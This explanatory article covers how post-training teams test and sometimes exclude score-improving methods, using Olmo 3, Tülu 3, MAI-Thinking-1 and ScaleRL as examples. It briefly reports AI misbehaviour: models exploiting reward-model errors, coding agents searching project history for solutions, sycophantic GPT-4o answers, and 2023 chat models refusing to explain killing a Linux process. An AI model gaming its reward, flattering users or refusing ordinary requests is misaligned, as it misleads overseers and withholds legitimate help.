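# How post-training teams decide which score-improving methods to leave out of a released model

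## What a post-training recipe is and what leaving a method out means

A large language model starts out as a base model, a network trained on trillions of words of text to predict what comes next. Post-training is all the training after that point, and it shapes how the model answers and acts. Post-training teams at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, and at non-profit laboratories such as the Allen Institute for AI, follow a recipe, which is the full list of data, training stages, reward signals and settings that produces a given model. A team tries more methods than it keeps, and many of the methods it rejects never worked. Others raised test scores, but the team left them out of the released model because, for example, they made its answers wordier or more flattering, or made the recipe too hard to maintain.

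A base model makes a poor assistant. Asked "In fewer than ten words, why is the sky blue?", it may continue with a second quiz question, because quiz questions on the web often come in lists. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this happens because the model was trained to predict the next word of a web page, which is a different task from following a user's instructions. They post-trained OpenAI's GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. Human graders preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

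### One prompt through three stages

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. For the sky prompt, a person or an existing model might write "Air scatters blue sunlight more than red." Training then adjusts the network to give each word of that answer a higher probability, given the prompt and the words before it. The score at this stage measures only how well the model predicts the example, so an equally correct answer worded differently earns no credit, and the model is trained to reproduce any mistakes in the example. The result therefore depends heavily on who wrote the examples. Contractors wrote the example answers for InstructGPT. For Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, two other language models wrote about 2.3 million worked solutions, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

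Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one marked better. Here the pair might be the seven-word answer above and a three-sentence reply that opens with "Great question!" The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, comparing both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The score measures how reliably the model now ranks pairs the way the marker did. The marker may be a person, an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers in a person's place), or a rule of thumb. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took many of their better answers from a large model and the worse ones from a much smaller model of the same family, assuming the large model's answer would usually be better.

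In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers itself instead of being given one, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, describes three signals that would suit the sky prompt: a program that checks a limit such as "fewer than 10 words", an LLM judge with a list of criteria, and a reward model, a separate network that predicts how people would rate an answer.

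Suppose the model writes four answers, and the word counter gives 1 to the two short ones and 0 to the two long ones. The algorithm subtracts the group's average (0.5) and divides by its standard deviation (also 0.5). The short answers get +1 and the long ones −1, so training makes the short answers more likely and the long ones less likely. The answer "Physics." would also get +1, because the counter measures only length and can't detect whether the reader learns anything. For prompts with explicit instructions, Microsoft AI therefore ranks the rewards, and the reward model affects training only when all the answers in a group follow the instruction equally well.

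### Over-optimization and Goodhart's law

Each of these scores stands in for something the team cannot measure directly, and it can stop tracking that thing when the team optimizes for it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, also gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In post-training, this happens as over-optimization, which means training so hard on an imperfect measure that the measure rises while the quality it stands for falls. Overfitting is different and comes from training data that are too narrow. Lambert recalls chat models of 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, an ordinary way of stopping a program. Critics called this "too much RLHF" (reinforcement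 learning from human feedback), but Lambert thinks the training method wasn't solely to blame. The developers' guidelines for data and the standing instructions given to the deployed model also mattered.

A toy case from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shows the mildest form. Let the reward for an answer equal its true quality plus random error, with both varying equally around zero. Pick an answer whose reward is 2. On average, 1 of those points is quality and the other is luck. If the error has three times the variance of the quality, only half a point is real. The general rule is

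expected quality = reward × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Harder selection still helps in this case. It just helps less than the reward suggests.

Quality falls only if the error has a pattern that the model can exploit. Suppose the people who compared answers about the sky tended to choose the ones that named the mechanism, so the reward model learned to score answers slightly higher for using the word "scattering". Early in training this helps, because the model's vague answers become more specific. After enough training, though, the model may write "Rayleigh scattering, molecular scattering, selective scattering, blue scattering", which at eight words is within the limit but explains nothing.

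Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall. A large reward model played the part of the human graders and labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized language models against the small reward models and watched the large one's score, which rose at first and later declined. Write *d* for the distance between the trained model and its starting point (the square root of a standard measure, the KL divergence). The true score under RL followed

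*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α sets the early gain and β the rate at which exploitation eats into it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log *d* = α/β − 1. A better reward model has a smaller β, so the team can train further before quality turns down.

The more recent *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the permitted divergence from the starting model. Once *K* passes log *M*, extra training against that reward risks harm for no further benefit. Taken at face value, the formula implies that doubling the maximum gain requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power. Both studies used a model in place of people, so they are good evidence for the shape of the curve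 but not for where the peak lies with real users.

Methods that do without a separate reward model also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and its relatives. Rewards are safer when a program can verify the answer, and Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, broadly accepts that this is why many teams then drop the usual penalty on drifting from the starting model. Models can still exploit these rewards, though. Microsoft AI had to remove later changes from the history of its practice software projects because its coding agents sometimes searched there for the solution.

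### How recipes grew

InstructGPT's recipe had three steps: SFT on about 13,000 prompts, reward model training on about 33,000 and RL on about 31,000. These datasets were small by current standards. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the recipes that followed.

| Year | Model | Main stages of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | SFT, reward model, RL |
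| 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | SFT, then repeated rounds of answer selection and RL, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety |
| 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | Six rounds of answer selection, SFT and DPO |
| 2024 | Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | SFT, DPO, RL with checkable rewards |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Initial SFT, RL for reasoning, SFT on selected answers, final RL |
| 2026 | MiMo Flash V2 (Xiaomi) | SFT, about six specialist models, distillation into one |

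By mid-2026 several developers were training many specialist models and merging them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve. The pattern is common but not universal. Lambert and Timbers found no mention of it in the report on Kimi K2.5, and GLM-5 went through RL for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general use. Lambert describes industry recipes as having a "shocking number of stages", with branches that split off and rejoin.

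Longer recipes mean more scores to watch, and a stage that raises some scores can lower others. This was already true of InstructGPT, where RL lowered results on some public tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original next-word training back in. Ettinger and colleagues publish scores after every stage for Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, a model meant for direct answers without long reasoning. Its RL stage raised the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 23.3 to 57.9, but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality judged by an LLM, from 69.7 to 59.8. The team kept the stage, but a team building mainly for conversation could have kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before it.

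### What counts as leaving a method out

In this report, a team leaves out a method when the method raises at least one score the team tracks, but the team drops it entirely, weakens it, moves it to another stage, or ships a checkpoint made without its full effect.

Olmo 3 Instruct is an example of weakening a method. In the team's preference data, the better answer was usually also the longer one, and models trained on such pairs became wordy. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the conversational pairs so that the two answers differed by at most 100 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Scores on AIME and MATH, another mathematics test, fell. But in the team's hands-on tests, which practitioners call vibe tests, people almost always preferred the model with shorter answers, and the team chose usability over higher scores. They then ran RL from two checkpoints, one with the best average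 score and one that scored slightly lower but behaved better in the hands-on test. They chose the final model based on average score, answer length and a further hands-on test.

Microsoft AI uses a safety check to limit the influence of its reward model. The reward model tracks human preference and improves general helpfulness, but an audit found that it gave a score of 3 or more out of 5 to 87.8 per cent of responses that broke the company's safety policy. The safety check therefore comes first in that part of training, and a response that fails it receives the minimum reward, however well it reads.

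Dropping a method that failed is ordinary experimental work and takes much less judgment than dropping one that raised scores. When the Olmo team tried further SFT on solutions from the model Qwen3 32B, performance fell. Other cases can be harder to classify. The same team updated the pipeline in which an LLM judge builds preference pairs, using a newer judge and newer models to write the answers. Ettinger and colleagues count the first attempt as a failure because the average over their tests was 55.4, against 55.5 with the old data. But AlpacaEval rose from 35.2 to 47.5, so a team that cared only about chat would have called it a success. Whether a method failed or was left out despite improving scores depends on which scores the team has agreed to count, and it helps to settle that before the results come in.

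The reasons for exclusion fall into a handful of groups, and one decision may rest on several.

- The gain is noise. Language models give different answers from run to run, and a difference of a tenth of a point, like the one just mentioned, is no ground for choosing either way. Ettinger and colleagues averaged three runs for their 7-billion-parameter models for this reason.
- Behaviour gets worse in a way the score misses or even rewards, as with the long answers.
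- The method clashes with another part of the recipe. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses the term "see-saw effect" for cases in which improving one skill degrades another.
- Upkeep costs more than the gain is worth. Microsoft AI saw some improvement from building its own tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and used an existing one because it fitted the company's tools. That was a pre-training choice, but the same reasoning applies to a fifth reward signal or an extra training stage.
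- The method conflicts with a principle. Microsoft AI does not train on the outputs of other companies' models, although it concedes that this is a faster way to acquire skills.

The last of these is not purely a matter of principle, because Microsoft AI also argues that skills copied from another model are harder to steer and less robust over long training, which experiments could test. The Olmo team, with different commitments, built its SFT stage largely on other models' outputs, which Microsoft AI rules out.

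### Who takes part

Researchers usually propose a change and run the first ablations, experiments that add, remove or swap one part of the recipe to measure its effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps at a large company in unusual detail. Staff test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into a release candidate, a checkpoint under consideration for launch. They evaluate the candidate on datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced model designers also talk to it and judge how it feels to use. Safety evaluations can block a launch, and for the most capable models people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. If the candidate still looks good, the company runs an A/B test, giving it to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the current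 version.

Microsoft's process is similar. Microsoft AI had people compare its model with a rival's on 1,276 everyday tasks, and its *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes human preference data as a direct signal of whether benchmark gains reach users.

These groups see different evidence, so they can reach different verdicts on the same candidate, and someone has to decide whose verdict determines whether it is released. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after good test results and a favourable A/B test, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

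## Testing whether a gain in score is real

Before a team weighs a gain in score against wordier or more flattering answers, it needs to know that the gain is real. A score can rise after a change for unrelated reasons, such as a lucky test run or a favourable random seed in training. The model may also have learned patterns specific to one test. Some gains are real in a small model but don't appear in the large one that the company plans to release. Teams distinguish these cases using ablations, repeated runs and held-out tests, and how much of this they do depends largely on their budget.

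### Adding, removing and swapping parts

An add-one ablation starts from a plain baseline and adds a single part of the recipe, such as one dataset. The team learns whether that part helps a model that has little else, and the test takes little compute because the baseline can be small. But a dataset that helps a weak baseline may add nothing to a full recipe in which other data already cover the same skill. Adding data also makes training longer, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the dataset's content.

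A leave-one-out ablation removes one part of the recipe and retrains the model without it. This is closer to the decision a team faces before launch, but it can't be done until the recipe is finished, and each run takes about as much compute as training on the full recipe. It can also mislead when two datasets teach the same skill. Removing either one barely changes the score, but a team that therefore removed both would lose the skill.

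A swap replaces one part of the recipe with another of the same kind, such as one set of coding examples with another. It shows which alternative scores higher, but not whether the recipe needs either. None of these designs measures how two changes interact, which requires a two-factor experiment.

Ettinger and colleagues chose the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think by testing candidate sources on a small base mix, because training on the full mix for every trial would have taken too much compute. The base mix had 100,000 worked solutions in mathematics, science and code. For each candidate source, they trained a separate model on the base mix plus up to 100,000 examples from that source. For coding sources, they also tried replacing the base mix's coding examples with the new ones. The table gives the average over nine tests and five of the individual scores. HumanEval tests whether a model can write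 short Python programs, IFEval tests whether it follows instructions that a program can check (such as a word limit), and GPQA consists of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Training data | Average | MATH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | IFEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 39.2 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 19.0 | 35.7 | 31.0 |
| + Aya (many languages) | 41.9 | 74.0 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 39.6 | 33.9 |
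| + WildChat and OpenAssistant (conversations) | 44.2 | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 48.8 | 31.7 |
| + Persona IF (precise instructions) | 45.9 | 74.5 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 70.4 | 31.3 |
| + Safety | 40.9 | 74.2 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 40.9 | 30.1 |
| + Synthetic 2 (verified reasoning) | 47.3 | 82.0 | 39.6 | 26.9 | 53.4 | 35.5 |
| Code swapped for Nemotron Code | 34.5 | 74.4 | 22.6 | 16.6 | 26.6 | 33.0 |
| Code swapped for Dolci Python Algorithms | 36.9 | 72.1 | 30.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 33.0 |

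Every addition raised the average, but the average hides large differences between tests. Persona IF raised it by 6.7 points, 3.9 of which came from IFEval, the test that most resembles the data. HumanEval fell by more than ten points, which a team building a coding assistant would treat as a warning.

In the safety row, the average rose by 1.7 even though none of the nine tests measures safety. Almost all of the rise came from AlpacaEval, which jumped from 19 to 33. The likely reason is that the base mix contained no ordinary conversation, so almost any data with chat-like requests taught the model to converse. Aya, WildChat and Persona IF each produced a similar jump. These gains won't add up in a final mix that contains all four datasets, which is the usual problem with add-one results.

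In one of the matching experiments for Olmo 3 Instruct, the average score was nearly useless because large gains and large losses cancelled out. Adding mathematics data moved the average only from 29.0 to 29.3. The score on MATH more than doubled, from 6.6 to 14.2, and GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, rose from 30.1 to 39.7, but IFEval fell from 61.7 to 54.0 and a set of mixed reasoning puzzles fell from 29.5 to 23.9.

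Leave-one-out results are easier to connect to a decision. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) removed four groups of data, one at a time, from the finished SFT mix of an 8-billion-parameter model. The rest of the mix could not make up for the loss of either the safety data or the mathematics data. The full mix averaged 60.1 over twelve tests. Without the safety data the average dropped to 58.0, mostly because the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores hardly moved. Without the mathematics data, GSM8K fell from 76.2 to 64.1 and MATH from 31.5 to 23.5.

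### How far scores move by chance

Scores vary from run to run because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. Ettinger and colleagues ran each of their tests three times on 14 models. The standard deviation averaged 1.48 points on GPQA and 1.24 on AlpacaEval, but only 0.25 on MATH and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Suppose a team runs GPQA once on its baseline and once on a model trained with a new method that in truth does nothing. Both scores carry noise, and the variances add, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of

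√(1.48² + 1.48²) ≈ 2.1 points.

About one time in six, the useless method will look at least 2.1 points better than the baseline.

Teams usually try more than one method. If a team tries 20 methods that have no real effect, compares them all with the same baseline score and keeps the best, that method will appear to gain about 2.8 points on average. This is because the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation here is 1.48 points (1.87 × 1.48 ≈ 2.8). Noise in the baseline doesn't change this average, but an unluckily low baseline score will make all 20 methods look good. The margin is very different on other tests.

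| Test | Noise in one run | Noise in the difference between two runs | Apparent gain of the best of 20 useless methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A one-point gain therefore deserves attention on MMLU but needs a rerun on GPQA. If the team reruns both the winner and the baseline, a method with no real effect has an expected gain of zero in the new scores. Averaging over several runs also reduces the noise, but slowly. With *k* runs of each model, the noise in a GPQA difference is 1.48 × √(2/*k*) points, so reducing it to half a point takes 18 runs of each.

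Unequal tuning has the same effect as trying many methods. If researchers train a model with a new method at four learning rates, keep the best result and compare it with a baseline trained at only one, the new method gains about 1.5 points on GPQA from the extra tries alone.

Averaging over many tests reduces noise with less compute than repeating one test. The noise in the difference between two nine-test averages is about 0.4 points, based on the published figures and assuming independent errors. By that measure, all five additions in the Olmo 3 ablations really changed the average. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that each dataset generally helped on at least one test, so they included a portion of every dataset they had tried. But a gain on at least one of nine tests is weak evidence that a dataset helps. A dataset with no effect has an even chance of beating the baseline on any one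 test, so its chance of doing so on at least one of nine is 1 − (1/2)⁹, or 99.8 per cent.

The rule can admit a dataset on weak evidence, as it did with Nemotron Code. When Nemotron Code replaced the coding examples in the base mix, eight of the nine scores fell, and the only rise was two points on GPQA, which is about the size of the noise. The final mix still contained about 114,000 Nemotron prompts. The ablation gave little support for including them, but doing so may have been the right choice, because the ablation tested the data only as a replacement and not as an addition.

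The noise figures are probably a little low for experiments of this kind, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs tends to be too small and small trial models may vary more than finished ones. HumanEval has 164 problems, and each of its scores in the ablations matches a whole number of problems solved (58 for the base mix, 50 with Aya and 41 with Persona IF), which suggests the models answered each problem only once. If so, chance could move a difference by as much as five points, so the loss of 17 problems with Persona IF is probably real, but the loss of eight with Aya may not be. For AIME, which has only 30 questions a year, the team averaged 32 answers to each question, which reduced the noise to 0.54 from the roughly 3 it would have been with one answer.

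A score also depends on which questions the test happens to include, and repeating the test doesn't reduce this source of error because the questions stay the same. A model that would solve half of all competition problems of a given type could easily score anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent on a particular set of 30. Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of this error, but one model may still happen to be better suited to those questions.

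Retraining a model adds to the noise from testing it repeatedly, because a new random seed changes, for instance, the order of the training examples. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with five seeds, and the average scores ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. With three seeds, the 70-billion-parameter version ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so a two-point change in an ablation at that size could be due to the seed alone. They kept the best seed at each size, which is sensible for a product but overstates the recipe's typical score. Another team repeating the recipe with a single seed should expect a slightly lower score. They also tried averaging the weights of models from different seeds, but left this out because the best merged model scored about the same as the best single run (60.2 against 60.1 at 8 billion parameters, and 72.5 against 72.6 at 70 billion).

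Recent work on evaluation error has moved from measuring noise to choosing tests that are less affected by it. Ettinger and colleagues chose tests for the Olmo 3 base models using a method that Heineman and colleagues published in 2025. They scored the last 50 checkpoints of one training run, which ought to be almost equally good, and ten different models trained with similar compute, which ought to differ. On a useful test, scores vary more among the ten models than among the 50 checkpoints. After this check, they replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where they could. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to switch between favouring yes and favouring no. They also excluded a test of predicting a program's output from the overall average because, although it measured something they cared about, it was noisy enough to obscure the results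 of the other tests.

### Development and held-out suites

Repeated runs guard against mistaking luck for improvement, but a team can still overfit its recipe to the tests. Each time researchers choose one dataset over another because of a score, they favour whatever helps on that test, including tricks that work nowhere else. After dozens of such choices, each of which may be reasonable, the development suite has in effect become part of the training process, even if the model has never seen a test question.

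Lambert and colleagues divided the tests for Tülu 3 into a development suite, which guided their choices, and a held-out suite, which they used to check those choices afterwards. Every skill had tests in both suites except safety, which had only development tests. For mathematics, for example, they used MATH during development and held out DeepMind Mathematics, and for coding they used HumanEval and held out the harder BigCodeBench. They designed the question format and grading of the held-out tests separately, so that habits from the development suite would not carry over.

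Instruction following gave the clearest result. IFEval covers 25 kinds of checkable constraint, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. To improve on it, the team had GPT-4o write nearly 30,000 training examples covering those same 25 kinds. They also wrote a held-out test, IFEval-OOD, with 52 other constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They then removed the "persona" data, which included these training examples, and compared results on the two tests. They did the same with the mathematics data.

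| Data removed from the SFT mix | Development test: full mix, then without | Held-out test: full mix, then without |
|---|---|---|
| Persona data | IFEval: 72.8, then 53.6 | IFEval-OOD: 17.6, then 18.0 |
| Mathematics data | MATH: 31.5, then 23.5 | DeepMind Mathematics: 32.3, then 23.3 |

The gain from the mathematics data carried over to another mathematics test. The persona data added 19 points on IFEval but nothing on the new constraints. A team with only the development suite would have recorded those 19 points as the recipe's largest improvement in instruction following. The researchers concluded that their choices had overfitted IFEval.

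The evidence for overfitting comes from comparing scores with and without the data. Low scores on IFEval-OOD alone do not prove it, because the new constraints may simply be harder. Overfitting is also not inevitable for this skill. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with RL on a wider range of constraints. When they extended that training for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, IFEval rose from 89.0 to 93.8, and IFBench, a test they had not used in development, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

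Held-out results need as much care as development results. The held-out coding test for Tülu 3 had 148 tasks, of which the 8-billion-parameter SFT model solved 17. A version trained without the persona data solved 16, a difference too small to be evidence either way. A change in answer format can also look like a change in ability. Lambert and colleagues found that their models had learned to write answers in LaTeX, the notation expected on MATH. On DeepMind Mathematics, where LaTeX is not expected, this habit interfered with the models' reasoning and sometimes prevented their final answers from being extracted. On MATH, a more lenient extraction method could raise a model's score by as much as ten points. A new recipe that only taught the model to put its answer in the form the extraction program recognizes would show the same improvement.

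A cruder problem is that test questions can leak into the training data, in which case a gain may be recall. Lambert and colleagues searched for training prompts that shared runs of eight tokens with test questions, and removed 11.3 per cent of one mathematics dataset because it overlapped with MATH. Several rounds of this cleaning slightly lowered the scores of their draft mixes. Microsoft AI found many copies of public tests on the code-sharing site GitHub, often with solutions. These copies distort experiments, and data meant to improve coding sometimes raised scores on obscure general knowledge as a result. The company filters near-copies of test questions out of its training data, but it considers the filters imperfect and relies on private tests for daily decisions. Neither filtering nor keeping test questions private would have caught the IFEval problem, because the persona examples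 were new sentences written to the test's specification.

A held-out suite becomes a second development suite if a team looks at the results, revises the recipe and looks again. Ettinger and colleagues set four tests aside while building the Olmo 3 base models and did not run their models on them until after release. But one of the four, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, was also in the suite that guided post-training, so it was a clean test of the base model but not of the finished assistant.

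### What testing costs, and the shortcuts it forces

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so testing them takes a lot of compute. While developing the Olmo 3 recipe on 7-billion-parameter models, Ettinger and colleagues spent between 10 and 20 per cent of their compute on evaluation. Running every test three times instead of once would have added 20 to 40 per cent to their total compute. Repeating the training with new seeds takes far more compute than repeating the tests.

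As a rule of thumb, developing a recipe costs 10 to 100 times as much as the final training runs, because it includes every mix, reward and setting the team tries and rejects. Published accounts rarely give enough detail to check this. Ettinger and colleagues report about nine days of post-training for Olmo 3 Think 32B, which covers applying the finished recipe but not the research behind it. Those nine days still included some searching. To choose a learning rate for SFT, they ran four candidates side by side on 256 GPUs each for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in all.

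RL was too slow and expensive for a full set of ablations, so the team took shortcuts, each of which rests on an assumption.

- They tried each dataset separately on an intermediate SFT checkpoint and watched the scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. This assumes that an early trend predicts the final result, and that a dataset which helps alone will help in a mix.
- They tested changes to the RL algorithm mainly on mathematics, assuming that a better way to learn mathematics is also a better way to learn conversation.
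- From time to time they ran the whole mixture to check that training stayed stable. These runs could reveal a serious clash between parts, but not which part was responsible for a small loss.
- They developed the RL data mix on the 7-billion-parameter model and used the same mix at 32 billion, without searching again.

They limited the cost of preference tuning in a similar way. Pairs of long reasoning traces are expensive to produce and train on, so they compared mixes of prompts using short, direct answers, then built reasoning versions of only the best three. This saves money if the mixes rank the same for reasoning models as for direct-answer models, which the short-answer experiments could not show.

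Olmo 3 Think scored well despite the shortcuts. A good final model is evidence for the recipe as a whole, but it doesn't show that every part is worth including. For many parts of an RL recipe, nobody has run the experiment needed to find out.

### Gains that shrink or vanish at scale

Testing on small models saves the most compute, but it works only if large models respond in the same way. Microsoft AI has found that the benefits of new designs and datasets often diminish as compute grows, so it tests pre-training changes on a "scaling ladder", a series of models of the same design but different sizes. The ladder for MAI-Thinking-1 runs from 365 million active parameters (those the model uses for each token) to about 36 billion.

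For each proposed change, researchers train models of several sizes, giving each the same number of training tokens per active parameter. They plot performance against training compute and measure the gap from the baseline's curve as the extra compute the baseline would need to match the changed model. A change is a good candidate if its advantage holds steady or grows with model size. If the advantage shrinks as models get larger, the change will probably help little in the final model, however well it did in the smallest ones. When Microsoft AI accepts a change, it becomes part of the baseline that the next proposal has to beat.

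The ladder reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. One published comparison used only the four smallest sizes, up to 2.6 billion active parameters, so applying its result to the final model meant extrapolating more than tenfold. The main training run also used several times as many tokens per parameter as most design experiments.

Gains can fade in larger models for more than one reason. Larger models use up the new information in a repetitive dataset sooner, as Microsoft AI observed in a study of duplicated web pages, so extra training on such data yields less. In post-training, a larger model may already have the skill. RL raised the GSM8K score of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 from 84.3 to 87.6 but left the 70-billion-parameter version unchanged at 93.5. For the 405-billion-parameter model, Lambert and colleagues dropped the GSM8K problems from RL, along with the IFEval-style prompts,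 which had done little in early runs. They kept the harder MATH problems, which still helped at that size, and the MATH score rose by more than five points within 25 training steps.

### Leave-one-out tests of an RL recipe

The nearest thing to a scaling ladder for RL comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Most of their experiments keep the model at 8 billion parameters and vary the length of training. They set aside 1,000 mathematics problems, measure the share of attempts that succeed as training goes on, and fit the curve

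*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*).

Here *C* is the compute spent so far, *R*₀ is the starting success rate, and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. A change to the recipe can raise the ceiling or help the model reach the same ceiling with less compute.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Two methods both start at a score of 0.20 with *B* = 1. The fast method has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain at 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow method has a ceiling of 0.60 and reaches half its gain at 4,000. After 4,000 GPU-hours the fast method leads by 0.44 to 0.40, and a team that stops there would discard the slow one. The curves cross at 8,000 GPU-hours, and by 16,000 the slow method leads by 0.52 to 0.48 and its lead is still growing.

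Khatri and colleagues saw crossings like this in practice. Small training batches looked better at first but then fell behind larger ones. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its performance ceiling. This makes it risky to judge a dataset by its first few hundred training steps. Fitted curves partly reduce this risk, because a team can use them to estimate the ceiling before reaching it. For stable recipes, curves fitted to the first half of a run closely predicted the second half.

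The study began with add-one experiments of about 4,000 GPU-hours and extended those that stayed stable. The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then ran leave-one-out experiments, in which each run returned one part of the recipe to its original setting and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Testing eight components this way takes 128,000 GPU-hours, more than the 100,000 used for the longest single run. Testing every combination of the eight would take 256 runs and about four million GPU-hours, compared with the more than 400,000 used for the whole study.

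The researchers trained the complete recipe three times to find out how large a difference had to be to be meaningful, and the ceilings varied by about 0.02 either way. Most of the leave-one-out versions reached ceilings similar to that of the full recipe, so few of the parts made a clear difference to the ceiling on their own. They had more effect on the speed of training. The steepness *B* was 2.01 with the recipe's chosen loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates of the model, and 1.77 with the older one.

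Some of these parts had looked far more important when the researchers added them to the baseline. The most striking example was a fix to numerical precision. In large-scale RL, one program generates the model's answers and another trains the model, and rounding causes the two to compute slightly different probabilities for each token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small differences can distort it. Calculating the model's final layer in FP32, a higher-precision 32-bit format, reduces the mismatch. Adding this fix to the baseline raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well outside the margin of error, but removing it from ScaleRL made little difference.

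Both results can be right. Khatri and colleagues attribute the large gain to numerical instability in the older loss functions. ScaleRL uses a different loss function that mostly avoids this instability, so the fix had little left to correct. They still argue for keeping parts that look redundant, because such parts can prevent trouble with other models and settings. That argument could justify keeping almost any unnecessary part of a recipe, but they tested it here. When they repeated the leave-one-out experiment on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model with 17 billion active parameters, the version with the fix did better.

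The study is a limited guide to released assistants. Its 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so its curves measure how well a recipe trains a model in one kind of mathematics. In some small-batch runs, scores on those problems kept rising after progress on outside tests had stalled. Three repeat runs also give only a rough margin of error. Still, few published studies have tested an RL recipe part by part at this scale. A team that had relied on the leave-one-out result at 8 billion parameters would have dropped the precision fix, which its larger model needed.

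## Looking for changes in behaviour that scores miss

Repeated runs and held-out tests can show that a gain is real, but only for skills that somebody has written a test for. A dataset that raises a mathematics score may also make the model ignore its instructions or answer a greeting with equations, while every score still looks fine. So teams also run hands-on tests, in which people question a checkpoint, read its answers and judge how it behaves.

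Teams run these tests in different ways. The testers may be the researchers who trained the model, colleagues who didn't, or paid raters from outside. Some work through a fixed list of questions, and others chat freely. Testers may see one checkpoint at a time, or two side by side with the names hidden. The team also has to decide how to use the testers' verdict. It can use the verdict to choose between two checkpoints that scored equally well, use it to reject a checkpoint that scored well, or give it no formal role in the decision.

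### Olmo 3's selection rule

Ettinger and colleagues wrote a set of test questions by hand while cleaning the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think. Many prompts in that data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. WildChat included requests that a text model can't fulfil, such as making a picture, and many bare greetings. A mathematics or coding test can't show whether removing such prompts helps, but the team judged from the model's answers that it did.

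The team did the same kind of inspection at each of the next steps, using scores to make a shortlist and the inspection to help choose from it. After SFT, they picked the best-scoring of several checkpoints trained at different learning rates, then tested each one with the hands-on questions. The final SFT model was a weighted average of two checkpoints. In preference tuning, they varied the learning rate and the amount of data, and again inspected the best candidates by hand. For Olmo 3 Instruct, they also varied how strictly they limited answer length. They took the best-scoring checkpoint at each limit and chose among these using hands-on tests and a comparison of score against length.

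Ettinger and colleagues then ran RL from both the top scorer and the slightly weaker checkpoint that behaved better. To choose the final model, they first ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score. When two tied, they gave more weight to tests on which longer answers don't help, because scores on MATH and AIME rise with length and a checkpoint could come first just by writing more. They finally ran another hands-on test to catch bad behaviour that the test suite didn't cover.

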